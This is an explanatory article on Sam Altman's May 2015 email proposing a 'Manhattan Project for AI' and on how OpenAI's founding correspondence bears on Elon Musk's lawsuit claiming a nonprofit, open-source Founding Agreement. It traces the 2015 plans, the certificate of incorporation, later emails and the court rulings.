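# Altman's 2015 "Manhattan Project for AI" email and the dispute over OpenAI's founding intent

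## The May 2015 email and the plan that grew from it

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. The idea goes back to 25 May that year, when Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to ask whether Altman's organisation, Y Combinator, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman and Musk became the laboratory's first co-chairs. Musk stepped down in 2018 and has fought Altman and OpenAI in court since 2024. He claims that the founders agreed to keep the laboratory nonprofit and open source, with its technology released for anyone to inspect, use and modify. Musk calls this bargain the Founding Agreement, and OpenAI denies that it existed. Both sides rely on the correspondence of 2015, and much of the dispute concerns how firmly the two men worded their proposals and how often they changed the plan.

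### Google, DeepMind and Y Combinator

In 2015 Musk ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Altman was president of Y Combinator (YC), a Silicon Valley start-up accelerator that gives young companies money and advice in return for a stake. Both men were worried about Google.

In *Complaint*, the filing that opened the first lawsuit, Musk (2024) traced the worry to a 2012 conversation with Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. He said a 2013 argument with Larry Page, who then ran Google, made it worse. By his account, Page thought machines replacing humans would merely be the next stage of evolution, and called Musk a "specist" for objecting. When Musk learned at the end of 2013 that Google meant to buy DeepMind, he and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy it themselves. They failed, and Google's purchase became public in January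 2014. This account comes from one litigant a decade after the events, though Musk's emails from 2015 show the same hostility to DeepMind.

In February 2015, Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that "superhuman machine intelligence" was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He argued that such a machine might wipe people out without hating them, while pursuing some other goal that required resources that people use. He felt that humans should fight this, but conceded that survival might not be possible.

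A few days later Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, called on the US and all other governments to regulate the technology. He wanted a new agency to monitor the companies working on it and to require safeguards past a certain point, such as developing it only on computers cut off from any network. He also wanted public money for groups that complied, especially those doing safety research. Altman expected the first superhuman system to come from a group of very smart people with a lot of resources, and he thought that what happened with that system would be very important. These views bear on what came next because they gave him a reason to care who was in the group.

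Later in March Altman asked Musk to help draft an open letter to the US government on AI. Musk alleged that Hassabis wrote to him in April about a rumour of the letter, and that he replied that without oversight an AI might do great harm and the public would then want the research banned. It is unclear what became of the letter. Musk alleged that it appeared on 28 October 2015 with more than eleven thousand signatures, including his own. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's emails, since in June he planned to release the letter himself once the laboratory was running, and offered to leave Musk's name off it. Musk's lawyers may have meant a different letter.

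### What Altman asked in May

The email is six sentences long and has the subject line "question". *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reprints it from the court record.

Altman began by writing that he had thought a lot about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". In February he had already considered superhuman machines very likely to arrive at some point. In May he added the conclusion that, if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

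Altman did not write why Google should not be first. Musk's lawyers later supplied a reason, arguing that a closed, for-profit company is an especially dangerous owner of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a human. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposes OpenAI's restructuring, reads the email in much the same way. It quotes the email in full under a heading that presents OpenAI's founding as an answer to "profit-driven" AGI development. Altman may well have meant this, but the only objection he put in writing was to one company, Google, and two sentences later he offered the staff a chance to do well financially from the project.

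Altman then asked Musk whether YC should launch a "Manhattan Project for AI." He thought they could get "many of the top ~50" to work on it, presumably the top AI researchers.

Altman suggested a structure in which "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". Technology could belong to the world because anyone may copy it, or because trustees hold it for everyone's benefit and decide who may use it, as with a museum's collection. Altman did not choose between these in May, and he mentioned neither open source nor publication. The nonprofit is the closest thing in the email to a commitment, and "some sort of" suggests that he had not yet worked out what kind.

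Yet in the same sentence, Altman promises the staff "startup-like compensation if it works". Employees of a start-up typically accept modest salaries in exchange for shares, which become valuable if the company succeeds. A nonprofit has no shares to give, and a charity may not hand its earnings to insiders. The email therefore left open how to pay people like founders in an organisation that nobody owns, and Altman and Musk spent part of the next six months on that question.

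Last, Altman wrote that they would obviously comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it, which fits his blog post of March.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, has drawn more attention than anything else in the email. Musk remarked in his complaint that the name "may be all too apt". It fits Altman's plan in only a few respects: he wanted to gather the best scientists in one place, quickly, and build something dangerous before a rival did. The Manhattan Project was a military programme under government control, whereas Altman proposed a private accelerator and a nonprofit. The phrase is also poor evidence for or against an intention to be open. Secrecy was central to the original project, but Altman wrote nothing about the laboratory keeping its work to itself, and "belongs to the world" suggests the opposite.

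Musk answered about two hours later: "Probably worth a conversation".

The email is good evidence of what Altman had in mind, or at least of how he chose to pitch it to Musk, because he wrote it before anyone had money or reputation at stake in how it was read. It is weak as a promise, since Altman asked a question and sketched what they "could" do, and Musk agreed to talk. Musk's complaint makes this easy to miss by omitting the words "Any thoughts on whether" and saying that Altman "had an idea" and "proposed" the nonprofit structure.

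### The June plan

A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent Musk a five-point plan, which Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces from an exhibit to the 2024 complaint. The aim was to build the "first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". The laboratory would start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building in Mountain View.

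Five governors would oversee it. Three of their names are blacked out in the 2024 exhibit, but the version shown at trial in 2026 includes all five. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's report for The Verge, lists them as Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Someone else would run the team, and Altman thought this person probably should not sit on the governing board.

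Here Altman sided with the trustees. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and where it was not obvious what that required, "the 5 of us would decide". In his only sentence on open source, he wrote that there would be an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". He thus assumed that the laboratory would release some of its work and withhold some, but left the decision about which for later.

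He also proposed solving the pay problem by giving researchers a competitive salary from the laboratory and, for the upside, equity in YC. The value of that equity would depend on hundreds of unrelated start-ups. Altman wrote that the reward would therefore be "uncorrelated to what they build", which should remove some of the conflict between getting rich and being careful.

The last two points concerned Musk. Altman hoped he would come by about once a month to talk to the researchers, or at least support the project publicly, which would help with recruiting. The letter on regulation could wait until the laboratory was under way.

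Musk replied "Agree on all" that night. This is much stronger than his answer in May and can fairly be read as assent to nonprofit ownership and a public purpose. It is weaker evidence of a promise of open source, because on that point Musk agreed to continue the discussion. The two men did not treat the June terms as settled, and by the end of the year they had dropped or changed most of them, several at Musk's request.

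### From YC AI to OpenAI

Altman and Musk discussed money and control again in October. According to Field, Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk and asked about a further $30 million over five years. Altman also proposed that he and Musk be the first two members of a Safety Board, a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. Musk wanted to discuss governance before committing money because he did not want to fund something that later went in the wrong direction.

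On 20 November, three weeks before the launch, Altman sent Musk a legal outline for the laboratory, a Delaware nonprofit to be called YC AI. Its board would consist of Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher they were recruiting, and would later elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. The outline thus included the October idea of a second key, which would restrict openness.

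Musk objected to YC's role and to the pay arrangement, but not to the restriction. He wrote that the laboratory should be "independent from (but supported by) YC" and that Altman's version sounded like a subsidiary. He also wrote that paying people a nonprofit salary together with YC stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". This directly challenged the arrangement Altman had proposed in June to resolve conflicts of interest. Musk thought it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American business corporation with shareholders.

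OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in a post titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, as proof that Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure from the start. He did question it, but he may not have done so for long. In another email from the same month, which Field summarised from the trial exhibits, Musk suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3", 501(c)(3) being the section of the US tax code that covers charities. It would aim to earn more than it spent and put the surplus into its own reserves. Field dates the email only to November. But Musk opened it by praising a call with Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Brockman wrote to Musk on 22 November to follow up on a call between them. If that was the same call, Musk had switched to favouring a pure charity within days of suggesting the C corp. He also proposed the name "Freemind",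 to convey that digital intelligence would be freely available to all, in contrast to what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". So Musk was already telling Altman that he thought of the laboratory as open in some broad sense.

Brockman's email of 22 November, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, included a link to a draft of the public announcement and a template for job offers. Under the template, each researcher would receive $175,000 a year, and a separate letter would add 0.25% of every YC batch (the group of start-ups YC funds at one time) for as long as the researcher was there.

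The draft announcement, YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, described the laboratory as the first group within YC Research, a nonprofit arm of the accelerator, and Musk as one of four advisers. It replaced the Manhattan Project comparison with one to the International Space Station, saying that AGI, like the station, should be "a feat accomplished by humankind and owned by the world". It also said the group would share its work freely with the world "at the researchers' discretion and with an exception for safety". The draft favoured sharing more than the June plan did, since it made sharing the norm, but it still left the choice to the researchers.

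Musk liked the draft, provided it became more neutral and less centred on YC. He wanted a far larger sum than the $100 million it mentioned, and a cash bonus as the default reward, which staff could convert into YC or possibly SpaceX stock. He got only part of the pay arrangement he wanted. According to Brockman's February 2016 pay summary, the founding team received a salary and 0.25% of YC stock, with the option of switching to a yearly bonus in cash or in YC or SpaceX shares.

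By 8 December the laboratory was called OpenAI. That day its certificate of incorporation was filed in Delaware, and Musk and Altman traded drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs. Musk's version described OpenAI as a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns", whose philosophy was to "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible". Altman kept most of this and added that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". Neither man used the words "open source" in these paragraphs. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. A founder can make promises to recruits, but a text written to attract them is a doubtful guide to the terms between the founders.

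The final statement of 11 December, which Conn (2015) reproduced the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, was worded more carefully than the drafts of 8 December. In it, OpenAI aims to do what is best for all of humanity, free of any "need to generate financial return", and AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The last two words appear in neither draft. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, left them out and told readers that the company would make any advances publicly available. A line about difficult work also replaced one about low pay that had been in both drafts. On the morning of the launch, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, and he asked Musk for permission to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

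Between May and December, every revision of the plan kept the nonprofit structure and the goal of benefiting the world, apart from Musk's brief preference for a C corp. Most of the tie to YC, which was the premise of Altman's original question, was dropped.

| | May | June | November | Launch in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | YC | A YC building | YC AI (Altman); independent of YC (Musk) | OpenAI, under its own name |
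| Legal form | "Some sort of nonprofit" | A foundation | Delaware nonprofit (Altman); C corp with a parallel nonprofit, and also a pure charity (Musk) | Delaware nonprofit |
| Control | Not mentioned | Five governors | Board of three, with two outsiders to follow | Musk and Altman as co-chairs |
| Rewards for staff | "Startup-like compensation" | Salary and YC equity | Salary and a share of YC batches (Brockman); convertible cash bonus (Musk) | Salary and YC stock, with a bonus as an alternative |
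| Sharing the technology | "Belongs to the world" | An "ongoing conversation" about open source | Free sharing at the researchers' discretion; board consent for dangerous releases | As broad as "is possible safely" |

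## Musk's claim of a founding agreement and OpenAI's denial

On 29 February 2024 Musk sued Altman, Brockman and eight OpenAI companies in the Superior Court in San Francisco. His lead claim was breach of a contract he called the Founding Agreement. Musk has never produced a signed copy or any single document that contains it. His lawyers assembled it from the 2015 emails, the certificate of incorporation and the founders' later conduct.

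### How the complaint builds a contract

In paragraph 24 of the complaint, Musk alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had agreed that the laboratory would be a nonprofit developing AGI for the benefit of humanity, not for a company seeking to maximise shareholders' profits. He said they had also agreed to make its technology open source, with "only countervailing safety considerations" to be weighed against this, and to hide nothing for commercial gain. In paragraph 25, he added that the certificate of incorporation, "among other places", recorded this agreement. The complaint's detailed history begins at paragraph 50 with the May 2015 email and continues through the June exchange to the launch.

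Musk's lawyers quoted the clause in the May email about "startup-like compensation", although it does not help them much. A charity may pay its staff well, so the clause does not contradict a promise to stay nonprofit, but it does make it harder to argue that the founders intended nobody to get rich from the work. The lawyers also quoted the June plan's line about a foundation owning the technology, followed by Musk's "Agree on all". They left out the sentence in which Altman put off deciding what to open-source, which appears only in the copy of the email attached as an exhibit.

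Musk said he gave OpenAI money, advice and help with recruiting in return for the agreement. He said he contributed more than $44 million between 2016 and September 2020, including over $15 million in 2016 and nearly $20 million in 2017. He also paid the rent on the first office, and he said his phone call on launch day persuaded Sutskever to leave Google.

Musk dated the breach to 2023. That March, OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 without publishing the design. Musk alleged that OpenAI had licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft, its main investor, and objected to Microsoft's observer seat on the board. In March 2019, OpenAI had announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary with capped investor returns. Musk did not treat its creation as a breach, and said the subsidiary's original purpose was to fund the nonprofit's mission. He also accepted Microsoft's exclusive 2020 licence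 to an earlier model, GPT-3, because OpenAI had published a detailed paper on the model and the licence did not extend to AGI.

The agreement Musk alleged in his 2024 complaint was looser than "nonprofit and open source" suggests, because it allowed a for-profit arm and exclusive commercial licences, at least until OpenAI built AGI. Musk therefore alleged that GPT-4 was already AGI and asked the court to declare it so.

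### What the certificate commits OpenAI to

The certificate of incorporation is the most formal document in Musk's case. Jonathan Levy, the incorporator, signed it on 8 December 2015. It does not mention Musk, Altman or Brockman.

Article Three of OpenAI, Inc.'s certificate of incorporation limits the corporation to charitable and educational purposes and adds that it "is not organized for the private gain of any person". Under Article Five, its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to those purposes, and none of its income or assets may benefit directors, officers or any private person. If the corporation dissolves, any remaining assets must go to another charity or to a government.

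The commitment to open source is weaker. The corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". "Seek to" requires an effort rather than a result, and "when applicable" is undefined. It could mean whenever OpenAI is able to release something, which would leave little room for secrecy, or whenever the directors judge that a release would benefit the public.

Neither reading quite matches paragraph 24, where safety is the only permitted reason for holding technology back. The certificate does not mention safety or limit secrecy to one reason, and the lawyers added the word "only". Musk's best textual argument is that secrecy for profit is hard to reconcile with "the public benefit" and the ban on private gain.

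OpenAI later removed the words "open source" from its certificate. In a motion for summary judgment, a request to decide the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) quoted the amended certificate of April 2020, which says the corporation "will seek to distribute" its technology for the public benefit when applicable. Nothing in the original certificate gives a founder or donor a veto over amendments, but if its wording recorded a contract with Musk, OpenAI would ordinarily have needed his consent to change the terms.

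### OpenAI's denial

OpenAI responded in court on 6 March 2024, the day after it published some of Musk's early emails on its blog. It filed *Defendants’ Application for Complex Designation* (2024), a procedural request for a judge who handles complicated cases, and the court granted it. In the filing, OpenAI's lawyers wrote, "There is no Founding Agreement, or any agreement at all with Musk". They called the agreement a fiction that Musk had invented to claim a share in the success of an organization he had abandoned.

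They argued that the certificate and the emails contained no promises to Musk, and that he had given contradictory accounts of which documents recorded the contract. They also wrote that he had nowhere alleged that his early donations were conditional on "a specific business plan". This was overstated, because in a separate claim in the same complaint Musk did allege that he gave "on the condition that" OpenAI remain a nonprofit dedicated to safe, open-source AGI. He lacked a letter or email from the time of his first gifts that imposed such a condition. OpenAI later added that its tax filings and audited accounts reported no donations with special restrictions, and that Musk had access to them and did not object.

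On 27 March OpenAI filed a demurrer, which asks a court to dismiss a claim because it would fail even if every alleged fact were true. OpenAI called the Founding Agreement "make-believe", Local News Matters reported.

### Do the documents make a contract?

A contract generally needs an offer, an acceptance, terms definite enough for a court to enforce, and consideration, which means each side gives or promises something in exchange. Most contracts do not need a signature, so the lack of one does not rule out a contract.

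The May email and Musk's reply were a question and an agreement to talk, so they contain neither an offer nor an acceptance.

The June exchange comes much closer to a founding agreement, since Musk accepted a detailed plan. But Musk sued Brockman, who had not yet joined in June, and OpenAI, Inc., which did not yet exist. An agreement between founders does not automatically bind a company they create later, although the company can adopt it.

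It is also unclear what Musk gave in exchange in June. Altman asked him for occasional visits or public support, not money. Musk alleged in a November 2024 amended complaint that he had agreed in June 2015 to commit funding if OpenAI would be a nonprofit. This is hard to reconcile with the emails of October 2015, when he had still not committed any money. The two men also did not write down how long the arrangement would last or whether the foundation could own a for-profit company, and they later disagreed on both points.

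The certificate has the definite terms that the June plan lacks, but it is a filing with the State of Delaware and contains no offer to anyone. Its duties are those of a charity, and a state attorney general normally enforces them. The certificate is strong evidence that the founders intended to create a nonprofit, but much weaker evidence that they promised Musk personally to keep it one.

All three documents give weaker support for an open-source promise. The May email does not mention open source. The June exchange left it for later discussion, and courts do not usually enforce an agreement to agree later. The certificate makes open source a goal, with undefined exceptions.

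OpenAI's conduct gives Musk's claim some support. It released the code and trained model for its first GPT system in 2018, and later the full version of GPT-2. But with GPT-3, it published a paper and licensed the model to Microsoft, and Musk counted that as compliance with the alleged agreement. If a paper was enough in 2020, it is hard to say how open the parties had agreed OpenAI would be.

### The argument from conduct and reliance

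Musk's strongest argument is that, even if no single document sets out an agreement, the founders' behaviour created what lawyers call an implied-in-fact contract. Altman proposed a nonprofit, Musk agreed, and they founded one. Musk then spent years funding it and recruiting for it, while OpenAI took his money and operated much as they had discussed. Founders who trust each other often leave such terms unwritten, and a court can infer what they meant from what they did. In 2017 Musk refused to keep funding OpenAI without a firm commitment to the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about that structure.

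Musk also claimed promissory estoppel, under which a court can enforce a clear promise that someone reasonably relied on to their detriment, even without a bargain. He would not have to show what he gave in exchange, but he would still have to show a clear promise.

OpenAI's best reply is that a donor and a charity would have behaved the same way without a contract. Donors give because they support a charity's purpose, and the charity pursues that purpose because its own rules require it. Musk was co-chair and could have attached written conditions to his gifts. The reply is persuasive on open source, where a clear promise is hard to find. It is less conclusive on nonprofit status, because Musk helped settle the structure as a founder and was not just a donor who liked it.

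*Elon Musk's chances against OpenAI look grim* (Hetzner, 2024) quoted Luís Calderón Gómez, a tax law specialist at Cardozo Law School, who thought Musk would have "a very strong case" if he could produce the founding agreement. Calderón Gómez advised him to present himself as a co-founder with a binding document rather than as a donor. Brian Quinn, who teaches corporate law at Boston College, said that when donors try to recover or redirect their gifts, "all those cases fail".

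Musk conceded much of the point at trial on 30 April 2026, when he acknowledged that no contract governed the terms of his donation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He testified that he had relied on the founding mission and the corporate charter: "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit". That sounds more like a donor relying on a charity's stated purpose than a party relying on a negotiated bargain. But Musk had already dropped his contract claim, so he had less reason to resist the question.

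### From contract to unjust enrichment

Musk withdrew the San Francisco suit on 11 June 2024, the day before the hearing on OpenAI's demurrer. He gave no explanation and, as Local News Matters noted, kept the right to file again. The state court never ruled on whether he had described a valid contract.

Musk sued again on 5 August, this time in federal court, with fifteen claims instead of five. The first was promissory fraud, which means making a promise with no intention of keeping it. He also accused Altman and others of violating the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a federal law aimed at organised crime. The sixth and seventh claims were breach of express contract and breach of implied contract.

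The fraud claims changed what Musk had to prove. In February he argued that Altman had made a real agreement and broken it eight years later. In August he called the nonprofit "the hook for Altman's long con", so he had to show that Altman was insincere when he made his promises. Musk had compared OpenAI to a charity that raises money to save the Amazon rainforest and then becomes a logging company. Quinn told Hetzner that this would not be fraud unless Altman was already planning the switch to logging when he raised the money. The 2015 emails are poor evidence of insincerity, since they record what Altman proposed and not whether he meant it.

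In October 2024, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the case. Its lawyers wrote that "the carcass of the 'Founding Agreement'" was "now lowercased and shunted to the back of the complaint". In November, Musk filed an amended complaint that moved the contract claims back to the front. It had 26 claims and added his AI company, xAI, as a plaintiff.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the contract claims on 1 May 2025 in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025). Both sides accepted that no single document contained the alleged contract, but Musk argued that emails from 2015 to 2019 together formed an express contract. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument and dismissed the express-contract claim for good. She allowed the implied-contract claim to continue because Musk had adequately alleged that the defendants' conduct created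 a contract.

A judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so her ruling did not establish that an implied contract existed. In an earlier order, she had called it a "toss-up" whether OpenAI made legally binding promises. Quinn had predicted that the court would throw out the whole case at the first opportunity, so Musk still did better than Quinn expected.

In the same order, she dismissed one of Musk's false-advertising claims, partly because he had helped write the December 2015 statements that he said misled him.

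On 22 May Musk filed his *Second Amended Complaint* (Musk, 2025), which kept the text of the dismissed express-contract claim. His lawyers explained in a footnote that the remaining claims would need extensive rewriting without it. In August Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the RICO claims and a claim that OpenAI had breached an implied duty of good faith. MLex (2025) reported that she found the good-faith claim duplicated the breach-of-contract claim.

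On 9 October 2025 Musk dropped the implied-contract claim and chose to pursue unjust enrichment instead. An unjust enrichment claim alleges that someone kept a benefit that fairness requires them to return, and a plaintiff can bring it without proving the terms of an agreement. Eight days later, in its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI wrote that Musk had "jettisoned his lead contract claim" after failing to support it under oath. The public version of the motion redacts the testimony OpenAI cited, so outsiders cannot check that description.

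No contract claim remained when the case went to trial in spring 2026, so the jury did not have to decide whether the Founding Agreement existed. No court has tested Musk's implied-contract theory against the evidence.

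## What the later emails and private notes show

On 5 March 2024, five days after Musk sued, OpenAI published four email exchanges as numbered notes to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), a blog post by Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and two colleagues. The exchanges date from November 2015, January 2016, February 2018 and December 2018, so OpenAI answered a claim about its origins mostly with emails from after its launch. It did not include the May 2015 email or the June exchange, both of which Musk had quoted in his complaint.

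Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI had used Musk's emails to show that he backed its plans to become a for-profit. The four exchanges do not show that he backed them. OpenAI did write in the post that in late 2017 Musk had wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and to be CEO, but it did not publish its evidence from those talks until December 2024.

### The $1 billion pledge

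In November 2015, Musk asked for a bigger figure than $100 million in the draft launch announcement. He suggested a $1 billion funding commitment and added, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." OpenAI compared this with what the nonprofit had raised by 2024, which was less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The comparison implies that Musk knew early on how much money the project needed and then failed to provide it.

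Musk certainly fell short of the pledge. Donors gave roughly $135 million in all, so covering the rest would have cost him about another $865 million, though he had set no deadline. The email is weaker evidence of what he thought the work would cost, because he said he wanted the bigger number to "avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. OpenAI itself says it only realised in 2017 that it would need billions.

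The pledge also isn't evidence that Musk expected a for-profit, since he offered the money for a laboratory that the draft described as a nonprofit. His sentence is closer to a promise than any other in the 2015 correspondence, including anything Altman wrote to him about open source.

At trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk whether he had contributed anywhere near $1 billion. "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," Musk answered, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He said he had also given his ideas and reputation, and that he had lost confidence in the team around 2017. In a 2023 post on X, he had put his donations at $100 million.

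Published totals for Musk's donations differ by several million dollars. Musk alleged more than $44 million in his first complaint and repeated the figure in a later one, which HackerNoon reposted. AP (2026) reported about $38 million, as Musk did on the stand. OpenAI's "less than $45M" fits both figures. In her January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers broke the $38 million down into $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. Subtracting the rent leaves about $25 million, which is five quarterly payments. Two full years would have had eight, but Musk stopped the payments in 2017.

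The complaint's $44 million seems to include the rent, although the complaint mentions the rent afterward as if it were extra. Its yearly figures include about $3.5 million each for 2018 and 2019, and by the judge's account, Musk's payments after he left the board in February 2018, just under $10 million in total, went on office space. The gap of about $6 million between the $44 million and the $38 million therefore seems to come from 2016 and 2017. Musk alleged nearly $35 million for those two years, while the judge's figures imply about $28 million. The reason for the difference is unclear. The $38 million figure is safer because Musk gave it under oath and the judge treated it as undisputed.

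### "Yup": the January 2016 exchange on openness

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, an unnamed correspondent wrote to Musk about interviews in which Musk had praised open-source AI. The writer warned that openness would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse, and linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay the blogger Scott Alexander had published on 17 December. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. *OpenAI Email Archives* has the whole thread.

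Sutskever replied within the hour. He took the essay to be about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly. He argued that if this happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He concluded that it would make sense for OpenAI to "start being less open" as AI came nearer. He wrote that the name referred to sharing the benefits of finished AI with everyone, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

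OpenAI inferred that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI", which is the best supported of its inferences. The exchange took place less than a month after the founding, and it fits the June plan, in which Altman had left open what to release. Two later exchanges also support the inference. In March 2016, Brockman asked Musk to check a draft answer for *Wired* magazine, which said that OpenAI gave away its research for now but might later hold back "a potentially dangerous technology". Musk replied "Sounds good". In April 2018, Altman sent him a draft charter that predicted less publishing because of "safety and security concerns", and Musk answered "Sounds fine".

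In all three cases, however, the reason for holding something back was safety, which Musk's version of the Founding Agreement allows for. None of the three mentions secrecy for commercial advantage. When Musk complained publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3 seemed like "the opposite of open", he was objecting to something he had not endorsed in these emails. The exchange also has no bearing on whether he consented to a for-profit, since a charity can keep dangerous research to itself.

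In the main text of its post, OpenAI ended its quotation from Sutskever just before a bracketed remark that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". The remark is awkward for OpenAI because it suggests that its early openness was partly meant to attract staff. It does not help Musk much, since he read it and agreed with the email.

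### Tesla and "billions per year"

Musk wrote the other two emails in 2018, after talks about a for-profit OpenAI had failed. On 31 January he told the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". That night Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, wrote to Musk that donations could never match Google's spending. Karpathy thought a for-profit OpenAI might attract investment but would lose its focus on research while it built a product. He preferred that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", with car sales paying for the AI work. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman and wrote that Karpathy was "exactly right".

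OpenAI presented the email as proof that Musk recognised the need for a for-profit. The email does make it hard to believe that he objected in principle to an AI laboratory depending on a company with shareholders. But a few hours earlier he had also given the founders another option, a major expansion of OpenAI itself, which he said would need far more "funds donated" and a stronger board. People who have an agreement can also discuss changing it. Musk's support for the Tesla plan shows that he would have given up OpenAI's independence on terms he liked, but not that he had agreed to let Altman and Brockman restructure it on their terms.

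In December 2018, ten months after leaving the board, Musk wrote that OpenAI's chance of being relevant without a dramatic change was "0%. Not 1%". He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He did not mention a legal form, but OpenAI can fairly infer that he no longer believed donations would pay for the work. According to Brockman's notes of a November 2017 meeting, Musk had already warned that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw a figure of $10 billion. The December 2018 email is a forecast made three years after the founding, so it is weak evidence of what anyone had promised in 2015.

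### The 2017 talks on a for-profit

OpenAI released its stronger evidence on 13 December 2024, in the post that also contained Musk's C corp email. The talks began after the founders concluded that they would need far more computing power. On 13 July 2017 Brockman met Musk and then texted Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that Musk had said a nonprofit "was def the right one early on, may not be the right one now". This is one of the few later messages that look back at the founding. It supports both Musk's claim that he had wanted a nonprofit in 2015 and OpenAI's claim that he did not regard the choice as permanent.

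Musk pushed the talks along. When an OpenAI system beat leading players of the video game *Dota 2* in one-on-one matches on 11 August, he told the founders that this was "the triggering event" for the next step. In early September, Brockman and Zilis texted about his "fairly non-negotiable" demand for 50 to 60% of the equity. On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. (The founders called this a "B-corp".)

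OpenAI accuses Musk in its post of demanding "absolute control". In a milder email of 13 September, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and he expected his influence to fall to 25% on a board of sixteen. He gave the jury a similar account in 2026, saying that new investors would soon dilute his majority.

On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the plan could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why he wanted so badly to be CEO. Altman later testified that when he brought up succession, Musk suggested he might pass control to his children (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

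The registration and the September emails are strong evidence that Musk was ready to replace OpenAI's purely nonprofit structure. His terms are hard to reconcile with his own account of the founding. In April 2016 he wrote that AI should not be "controlled by any one company or person" and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." But his willingness to negotiate in 2017 does not settle what he and Altman agreed to in 2015.

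### The ultimatum and Altman's answer

Nine minutes after Sutskever and Brockman sent their email, Musk ended the talks. "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit," he wrote. He said he would stop funding OpenAI "until you have made a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was a fool giving free money to a start-up. Altman replied the next morning that he "remain[ed] enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" A day later Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with the nonprofit, and that Altman was "great with keeping" it.

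This is much better evidence for Musk than anything from 2015, because he tied his money to the nonprofit in writing and the other three all reassured him. He testified that he knew about the for-profit discussions but that Altman had told him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, according to Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026).

Reading the exchange as a promise still has problems. People can be enthusiastic about a structure without promising to keep it forever. The "commitment to stay" may have meant that Brockman and Sutskever should not leave, since Zilis reported that they knew they would have to guarantee they "won't go off doing something else". Musk also did not write that the others had promised him a nonprofit in 2015, which he would naturally have mentioned if he thought they had. He had already given most of the $38 million,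 and the later payments he could have made in reliance on these assurances were mainly the rent.

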